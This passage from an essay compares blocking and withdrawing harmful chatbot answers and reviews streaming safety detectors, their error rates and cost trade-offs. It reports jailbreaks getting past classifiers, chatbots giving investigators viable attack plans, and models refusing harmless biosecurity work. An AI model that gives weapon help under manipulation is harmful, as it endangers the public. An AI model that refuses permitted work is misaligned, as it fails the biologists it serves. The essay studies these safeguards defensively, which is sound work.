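The reviews also show why such answers are hard to catch in time. Experts had to read the conversations to judge their accuracy, whereas a safety check on a streaming answer has a few seconds at most. A developer can make the check more cautious by having it stop answers based on their subject, but it will then also stop more answers to doctors and researchers.

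### Would the answer have made a difference?

If the user could have found the same instructions in a library, the AI's output did little additional harm, so retracting it can undo only a little. Secrecy News' *NY Times Story Leads to Shutdown of Iraqi Document Site* raised this objection in 2006, arguing that the basics of building nuclear weapons had been public for decades and that people had wrongly announced the loss of the bomb's secret several times since the 1940s. Pearl makes a similar point about Boko Haram, a Nigerian militant group whose members reportedly asked a chatbot for motorcycle advice before an attack, when a good book on off-road riding would probably have helped them too.

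However, public information can still take a lot of work to find, check and put together, which is why officials considered the 2009 list sensitive even though most of its contents were already public. A chatbot can do this work on request. *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026) describes tests in which GAO investigators got attack plans they considered viable from all four of the most-used chatbots, each in less than 12 hours. A chatbot can also bring up things the user would not have known to look for. David Relman, a microbiologist whom an AI company hired to test its chatbot, told The New York Times that it answered questions he "hadn't thought to ask", as quoted by SarkariForms.

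Settling the question requires comparing people who have a chatbot with people who have only the internet. *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* describes an early OpenAI experiment that did this with 50 biology experts and 50 students. The chatbot seemed to help slightly, but the improvement was too small to be conclusive. We can infer little from this result about today's much more capable models, though the comparison is still the right one to make.

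Another objection is that withdrawal often leaves the user with only a partial answer, which may be useless. This is plausible for a long procedure that fails if any step is missing. If the application deletes the answer after the user has read 11 words, as in the earlier example, they have probably learned nothing useful about the procedure. But 11 words are enough for a short idea, and many chatbot answers begin with a summary of the main point. An expert may also need only one missing detail. The value of a fragment depends on what the reader already knows, which a safety check can't detect.

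If a product deletes an answer but lets the conversation continue, the user can also ask for the remaining steps, and the check may miss them in a later answer. Developers should therefore look at the whole conversation rather than assume that a fragment is harmless because it is incomplete.

The third objection is that a person with perfect instructions may still be unable to carry them out. Making a viable virus takes specialised knowledge, equipment and repeated hands-on work, according to scientists quoted in Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports*. The same article mentions a study in which ChatGPT outperformed most expert virologists on difficult questions about laboratory procedures. Good answers don't replace practical skill, but they could help a beginner work out why an attempt failed. OpenAI warned that future models might provide "novice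 uplift", meaning that they could enable people with little scientific training to make dangerous weapons (Fortune, 2025).

If hands-on skill is the main barrier, the first answer matters less than the coaching that follows it. A beginner whose experiment fails needs to ask what went wrong, probably many times, and a company that cuts them off after the first answer can still withhold that help. This argument is weaker when a machine supplies the skill. A computer can run harmful code for someone who does not understand it, and a 3D printer can make most of a gun from a file.

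### What late action can still do

Deleting a dangerous answer does little on its own if the user can ask the question again. The company can do more by ending the conversation, suspending the account and, in serious cases, alerting investigators. According to BGR, OpenAI's policy in June 2025 allowed all three, with the police involved only in "egregious cases".

The benefit of cutting someone off depends on how much more help they needed. In an invented example, 100 people ask a chatbot for help with an attack. If it keeps helping them, 12 succeed. If the company bans them after the first answer, four succeed, and if it blocks that answer as well, two do. The share undone by the ban is

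U = (12 − 4) / (12 − 2) = 0.8

If the first answer instead contained a short idea that was nearly all they needed, 11 might succeed despite the ban, and U would be only 0.1.

People can also turn to another chatbot. Suppose that half of those who would have failed for lack of help get it from a competitor. Eight people then succeed after a ban, and seven succeed if the company had blocked the first answer:

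U = (12 − 8) / (12 − 7) = 0.8

U is unchanged, but the ban now prevents four attacks instead of eight. Other sources of help reduce the benefits of blocking and withdrawal by the same proportion. The GAO tests suggest this is a realistic concern, since none of the four chatbots reliably refused.

Alerting investigators can prevent harm even after the user has learned everything they need, because it targets the person instead of the information. It is also the measure most likely to hurt innocent people. If 500 users ask about poisons and five of them are dangerous, reporting everyone would expose 495 novelists, students and curious people to a police inquiry. Reporting only users who mention a victim or a plan would spare most of these people, but it would miss dangerous users who are careful to mention neither. Investigators also need to know what the user learned, so a company that deletes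 an answer from the screen should keep a secure record of it.

When The Wall Street Journal's report appeared, US law did not require AI companies to report such users. CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) describes a bill introduced in June 2026 that would require developers of the most advanced models to report dangerous capabilities and safety incidents within seven days. That deadline is quick for a regulator trying to learn from an incident, but it could be too slow to stop someone who already has instructions.

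People can sometimes make accurate information less useful by changing what it describes. A company can fix a software flaw after a chatbot has explained how to exploit it, and the explanation then works only on systems without the fix. After the 2009 list appeared, officials asked the nuclear sites to review their security. The sites decided their existing protection was sufficient, but they could otherwise have moved materials or added guards.

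Suppliers can make the materials for a poison or a virus harder to get, even though nobody can change its chemistry or biology. CybersecAsia reports that AI industry leaders have asked Congress to require companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen orders for dangerous sequences. Ynetnews cites a study in which some screening systems missed variants designed with AI. Where screening works, though, it can stop even someone who remembers the whole answer, whichever chatbot it came from.

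## Blocking before display compared with withdrawing afterwards

Blocking a harmful answer before display avoids the problems of withdrawing it later, but it makes every user wait for the check, including the vast majority whose answers are harmless. The wait is easier to justify when withdrawing the answer after display would undo little of the harm.

### The cost of waiting

NVIDIA's *Working with Streaming Output* reports a timing test of 20 requests to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The first text arrived after an average of 0.55 seconds with streaming on and 3.68 seconds with it off. The wait also varied much more without streaming, reaching 7.4 seconds at its longest, compared with 0.9 seconds with streaming.

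The test compared two extremes. With streaming off, nothing appeared until the model had written the whole answer. With streaming on, NVIDIA used its default setting, which sends each chunk to the user before checking it, so this faster option could not block harmful text before it appeared.

NVIDIA did not time the middle option, which checks each chunk before releasing it. At 80 tokens a second (about the 60 words a second assumed earlier), a model needs 2.5 seconds to fill NVIDIA's default chunk of 200 tokens and 0.6 seconds to fill a chunk of 50. The user also waits for the check. Smaller chunks bring the first text sooner, but NVIDIA notes that they require more checks, each with less text to judge.

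The difference between these options grows with the length of the answer. At the same speed, a model takes 13 seconds to write 800 words, and a user who sees nothing for that long may well give up. If the text arrives in checked chunks, the user still waits only about 2.5 seconds for the first one. An application that needs the complete answer before it can act, for example to fill in a form, gains nothing from streaming, so blocking adds only the time the check takes.

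### Mistakes in both directions

Checks also stop some harmless answers. *PGuard* (2026), from a research group at Alibaba, tested several detectors on answers that it treats as harmless. Some came from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and some from Alpaca, a set of simple instructions. Others answered harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as how to kill a computer process. The table shows the share each detector wrongly flagged. Qwen3Guard-Stream and the streaming content monitor judge an answer while the model is writing it, but WildGuard judges complete answers.

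| Detector | Real conversations | Simple instructions | Harmless requests that look harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Streaming content monitor | 9.06% | 1.48% | 6.24% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 1.94% | 0.12% | 0.45% |
| WildGuard | 1.43% | 0.35% | 0.31% |
| PGuard (range across versions) | 4.43% to 5.44% | 0.14% to 0.24% | 4.20% to 7.10% |

Real users sometimes ask for harmful things, so a few of the flagged WildChat answers may have been harmful. The rates also depend heavily on how researchers run the test. Three groups tested Qwen3Guard-Stream on harmless answers from the XSTest collection and found false-positive rates of 0.76%, 3.8% and 4.6%.

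Companies can achieve lower rates of mistaken refusal on their own traffic. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the company's first system raised refusals of harmless questions by 0.38 percentage points. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the newer system refuses 0.05% of production traffic, which presumably includes some justified refusals.

Even with a low false-positive rate, a detector can stop far more harmless answers than harmful ones, because harmful answers are rare. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is harmful and a detector catches 90% of those. In a million answers, it would catch 90 harmful ones. If it also flagged 2% of harmless answers, it would stop about 20,000 of them, or 222 for every harmful one it caught. If it flagged only 0.05% of harmless answers, it would stop about 500, or between five and six for every harmful one it caught.

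Blocking does not stop harmful answers that the detector misses. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* describes automated tests from early 2025 that used jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. The jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time against the model alone and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers. A product that used the same classifiers to withdraw answers after display would have missed the same 4.4%.

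### Stopping an answer partway

A product can also run a detector on the text as the model writes it and stop the answer as soon as the detector finds a problem. Detectors trained on complete answers often do this badly. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, trained one on complete answers using a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. Its score fell from 0.93 to 0.79 when they ran it on unfinished answers.

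That score is the macro F1. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged answers that really are harmful, with recall, the share of harmful answers that the detector flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro F1 averages this figure with the equivalent one for harmless answers.

Li and colleagues built the streaming content monitor to work on unfinished text. They trained it on part of a collection of about 29,000 answers, each labelled as a whole and word by word. Labelling every word by hand would have taken too long, so a language model labelled each sentence, and the researchers counted the nouns, verbs and adjectives in harmful sentences as harmful words. The whole-answer labels helped the monitor predict where an unfinished answer was likely to lead. Training also penalised inconsistent judgments, such as rating an answer harmful but none of its words.

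The monitor scores each new token and stops the answer once it has counted k harmful ones. A low k catches more harmful answers but also stops more harmless ones. As Li and colleagues raised k, precision rose from about 0.84 to 0.98, while recall fell from about 0.99 to 0.91. They suggest a low k for children's products and a higher one for customer service.

With k chosen to balance the two, the monitor achieved a macro F1 above 0.95, about the same as detectors that judge the complete answer, while using only the first 18% of the tokens on average. It stopped about half of the harmful answers within the first 10% of their length and over 80% within the first 30%.

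Those results come from answers similar to those the monitor was trained on, and it has performed worse on other data. *PGuard* reports that its F1 for harmful answers was 0.97 on Li and colleagues' own data but averaged 0.78 across eight datasets. *NExT-Guard* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 0.75 across three datasets.

*Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector called StreamGuard, which estimates how harmful the rest of an answer is likely to be instead of judging whether the text so far is harmful. For example, the opening words of a bomb recipe contain no instructions, but most continuations would.

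To train StreamGuard, the researchers took partial answers and had four language models each write four continuations of every one. Another model rated the harmfulness of the 16 completed answers from 0 to 1, and StreamGuard learned to predict the average rating. If 12 answers were rated 1 and four were rated 0, the target was 0.75. Because the ratings are averaged, a common opening such as "The" does not count as dangerous just because one answer that began with it was harmful.

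StreamGuard's average F1 on six collections of answers was 81.9 out of 100, slightly higher than the 80.4 of Qwen3Guard-Stream, which was trained to find the point where an answer first becomes harmful. The difference was clearer in a test on 813 harmful answers, of which StreamGuard missed 4.9% and Qwen3Guard-Stream 7.9%. The two flagged almost the same share of harmless answers (4.5% and 4.6%). When Kavumba and colleagues trained StreamGuard on the worst continuation instead of the average, it missed 3.8% of the harmful answers but flagged 6.8% of the harmless ones.

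Researchers disagree about whether a detector should fire before any harmful text appears. Fang and colleagues had people mark where the harm began in 300 answers, and found that the streaming content monitor and Qwen3Guard-Stream often fired before that point. They think the detectors were overreacting to individual words, and *FreoStream* (2026) likewise describes streaming detectors as prone to blocking sensitive but harmless text. But StreamGuard is designed to fire early, which protects the user if the answer was about to become harmful. Fang and colleagues' 300 answers all contained harmful text, so their comparison can't show how often early firing was correct only by chance.

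### What has already appeared

A detector that stops an answer early may still fire after the harmful part has begun. Kavumba and colleagues counted StreamGuard as on time if it fired by the end of the harmful sentence, which it did for 92.6% of the 813 answers. By then, the user could have received nearly all of that sentence. For another 2.5%, it fired after the sentence had ended.

The harmful answers in Li and colleagues' data averaged about 416 words, so 18% of one is roughly 75 words. At the speeds assumed earlier, the user would have read about five of those words when the detector fired, and could read the rest if the application did not delete them.

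The time the detector takes to reach a decision adds little to this. Suppose it needs r milliseconds for each decision and the model needs g milliseconds for each token. The number of extra tokens that appear while the detector is working is then about

extra tokens = r / g, rounded up, minus 1

Kavumba and colleagues measured the detector's running time, r, at 2.4 to 9.5 milliseconds. The faster of their two models took 9.8 milliseconds per token, so no extra tokens would appear while the detector ran. If the detector took two and a half times as long as the model, two extra tokens would appear. Most of the exposure comes from text displayed before the detector had enough evidence to stop the answer.

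### Holding back a sentence

A short buffer can keep much of this text off the screen. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the application hides each new sentence while a detector checks it. The model writes the next sentence during the check, so it doesn't have to wait. The user sees the sentence if it passes. If it fails, the application can stop the answer without showing it.

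Yu and colleagues simulated the delay using recorded answers that averaged 16 chunks of about ten tokens each. Each check took 36 milliseconds. Pausing the model for every check would have added 576 milliseconds in total, but the checks ran while the model was writing, so only the last one added any delay. This works as long as checking a chunk takes less time than writing one. At 160 tokens a second, the model writes ten tokens in 62.5 milliseconds, so the check finishes in time. At 320 tokens a second, writing them takes only about 31 milliseconds, so the checks fall slightly behind and the total delay rises to about 103 milliseconds.

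The user also has to wait for the first chunk to finish. At 80 tokens a second, ten tokens take 0.125 seconds, so the first text would appear about 0.16 seconds later than without a check. This delay is about a twentieth of the difference in NVIDIA's test.

The buffer has to be at least as long as the detector's lag. If the detector fires g tokens after the harm begins and the application holds back b tokens, then

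harmful tokens shown = g − b, or 0 if b is larger

If a detector needs 30 tokens to recognise the harm, a ten-token buffer would let 20 of them through. A 30-token buffer would let none through and takes less than 0.4 seconds to fill. Microsoft guarantees a signal within 1,000 characters, and a buffer that long would hold about 167 words and take about 2.8 seconds to fill. That is nearly as long as the average wait without streaming in NVIDIA's test.

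Yu and colleagues' detector caught 90.5% of harmful answers within two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.4% of harmless ones. On their own test collection, it caught 55% of harmful answers after one sentence and 90% after two. They counted sentences from the start of the answer rather than the start of the harm, so we can't tell how often a one-sentence buffer would have kept the harmful part hidden. If the harm was often already in the first sentence, holding back two sentences would protect users noticeably better than holding back one.

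*ADTGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that checks every token before the product releases it. This adds very little delay, but it can't take back words that become harmful only in light of later ones. The method also relies on signals from inside the model, so a company that rents access to someone else's model could not use it.

### When blocking is worth the delay

Suppose a developer has one detector and can use it either to block answers or to withdraw them. Let p be the share of answers that are harmful, d the share of those that the detector catches, H the harm one of them does if it stays on the screen, and U the share undone by withdrawal. Let L be the cost of the delay for each answer. (In the first section, L stood for the harm of a text left in place.) The average cost per answer is then

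blocking: p × (1 − d) × H + L

withdrawal: p × (1 − d) × H + p × d × H × (1 − U)

Both lines begin with the harm from answers that the detector misses, which is the same either way. Blocking is therefore better when

p × d × H × (1 − U) > L

The developer should block if withdrawal would leave behind more harm than making everyone wait would cause. The table shows how large H has to be to justify blocking when one answer in 10,000 is harmful and the detector catches 90% of those.

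| Share undone by withdrawal (U) | Blocking is better if H is more than |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 11,700 × L |
| 0.5 | 22,200 × L |
| 0.9 | 111,000 × L |
| 0.99 | 1.1 million × L |

Between the first two rows, U rises tenfold but the threshold only about doubles, because the rule depends on the share of harm that remains, 1 − U, which falls from 0.95 to 0.5. A developer needs a precise estimate of U only if withdrawal undoes nearly all the harm, which is unlikely for silent deletion. The severity of the harm varies far more, from a wasted trip to a closed museum to a fatal overdose.

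To express the thresholds in money, suppose a user's time is worth $20 an hour. The extra 3.1 seconds in NVIDIA's test then cost 1.7 cents per answer. Blocking would be worthwhile if a harmful answer did more than about $390 of damage at U = 0.5, or $200 at U = 0.05. The damage from a wrong opening time is below both figures, and the damage from a wrong dose that puts someone in hospital is well above them.

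The one-sentence buffer delays the answer by 0.16 seconds, which costs less than a tenth of a cent and lowers the thresholds to about $20 and $10. A developer who is unsure whether to block can therefore gain more from a faster check than from a better estimate of U, if the faster check catches about as many harmful answers.

If U is above 1, as it was for some thorough corrections, blocking is never the better choice under the rule. But a developer could give people the same facts without misleading them first.

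### What the rule leaves out

The rule assumes that a false positive costs the same whether the product blocks the answer or withdraws it. Withdrawal may cost less if the user benefited from the answer before it disappeared. But watching a good answer vanish can be more annoying than never seeing it, and the user may conclude that a true statement was false. To account for the difference, the developer can subtract the cost of wrongly withdrawing an answer from the cost of wrongly blocking it, multiply the result by the false-positive rate f, and add that to L. For example, if f is 2% and wrongly blocking an answer costs 10 cents more than wrongly withdrawing it, the developer adds 0.2 cents per answer to L.

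False positives matter even more when the choice is between withdrawing flagged answers and leaving them up. If E is the cost of wrongly deleting a useful answer, withdrawal does more good than harm when

p × d × H × U > f × E

With the same p and d and a false-positive rate of 2%, H has to be at least 444 times E if U is 0.5, and 4,444 times E if U is 0.05. These figures treat the share of harmless answers as 1, since nearly all answers are harmless. Because a tenfold drop in U raises the threshold tenfold, how well withdrawal works matters a great deal to a developer who can't block.

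Rare catastrophes are harder to account for, because they can greatly raise H, which is an average, yet be too rare to show up in a sample. Suppose one harmful answer in a million contributes to a disaster that costs $10 billion. That adds $10,000 to H, far above the thresholds of $200 and $390. But a developer who investigated 1,000 harmful answers would almost certainly find no such disaster, and might put H at a few dollars. For subjects such as biological weapons, the developer has to estimate H from the worst plausible outcome as well as from past incidents. Another reason to block is that withdrawal undoes little of the harm when someone wanted dangerous instructions and has already read them.

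The developer can use different rules for different subjects. Suppose 1% of questions are about medicine doses but produce half of all harmful answers. Within that 1%, one answer in 200 is harmful, and at U = 0.5 blocking is worthwhile if H exceeds 444 × L. For all other questions, the threshold is about 44,000 × L. The developer could make users wait for a full check of answers about doses, and stream all other answers.

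PGuard already lets developers set a separate threshold for each category of harm and decide whether the application should report a flagged answer, interrupt it or redirect it. However, false positives can be most common in the subjects where blocking is most valuable. In a biosecurity screening task described in *BioFirewall* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 refused to engage with 38% of harmless sequences, and Claude Opus 4.8 with 7%. These refusals came from the models themselves, not from a separate detector, but a cautious detector could cause biologists the same trouble.

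### Withdrawal as a second layer

A developer can also combine checks, for example by running a quick check on every answer and a slower, more accurate one on the answers that the first check flags. In a test in *PGuard*, the quick check flagged 0.215% of the answers to simple instructions, and the second check cleared most of those, so the product would have blocked only 0.056%. Anthropic's newer classifiers work similarly. A probe of the model's internal activity, which takes little computation, screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a more powerful classifier. According to Anthropic, the whole system adds about 1% to computing costs.

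An application could hold back text only while the slower check is running, so most users would notice no delay. If 1% of answers were held for three seconds, the average delay would be 0.03 seconds.

This arrangement reduces false positives, but it can't catch harmful answers that passed the quick check, because the slower check never receives them. To catch those, the developer needs a later check on answers that users have already seen, and withdrawal is then the only option left. If the first check catches a share d₁ of harmful answers and the later one catches a share d₂ of the rest, the share of the harm that remains is

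(1 − d₁) × (1 − d₂ × U)

Withdrawal is a useful addition to blocking but a poor replacement for it. Suppose the first check catches 90% of harmful outputs and a later check catches half of those it missed. Blocking alone leaves 10% of the harm. Adding withdrawal reduces this to 7.5% if withdrawing an output undoes half of its harm (U = 0.5), but only to 9.75% if it undoes 5% (U = 0.05). If the first check were used only to withdraw outputs after display, 55% of the harm would remain at U = 0.5 and 95.5% at U = 0.05.

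The later check may catch fewer than half of the answers the first one missed, because two detectors trained on similar examples tend to miss the same things. It helps most if it works differently from the first, and it has time to process the whole conversation or pass the answer to a human reviewer.

The later check also has to be very accurate, because in this example only one answer in 100,000 is both harmful and still on the screen. With U at 0.5 and a false-positive rate of 0.05%, withdrawal is worthwhile only if a harmful answer does at least 200 times as much damage as wrongly deleting a useful one. At a false-positive rate of 2%, it would have to do at least 8,000 times as much. For less serious errors, the developer could add a warning to a doubtful answer instead of deleting it, which does the user much less harm if the check was wrong.

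A later check can also use information that did not exist when the model wrote the answer. Suppose a developer discovers that a model has spent the past week stating the wrong dose for a medicine. The developer can no longer block those answers, but can search past conversations to find everyone who received them and send those users a correction.
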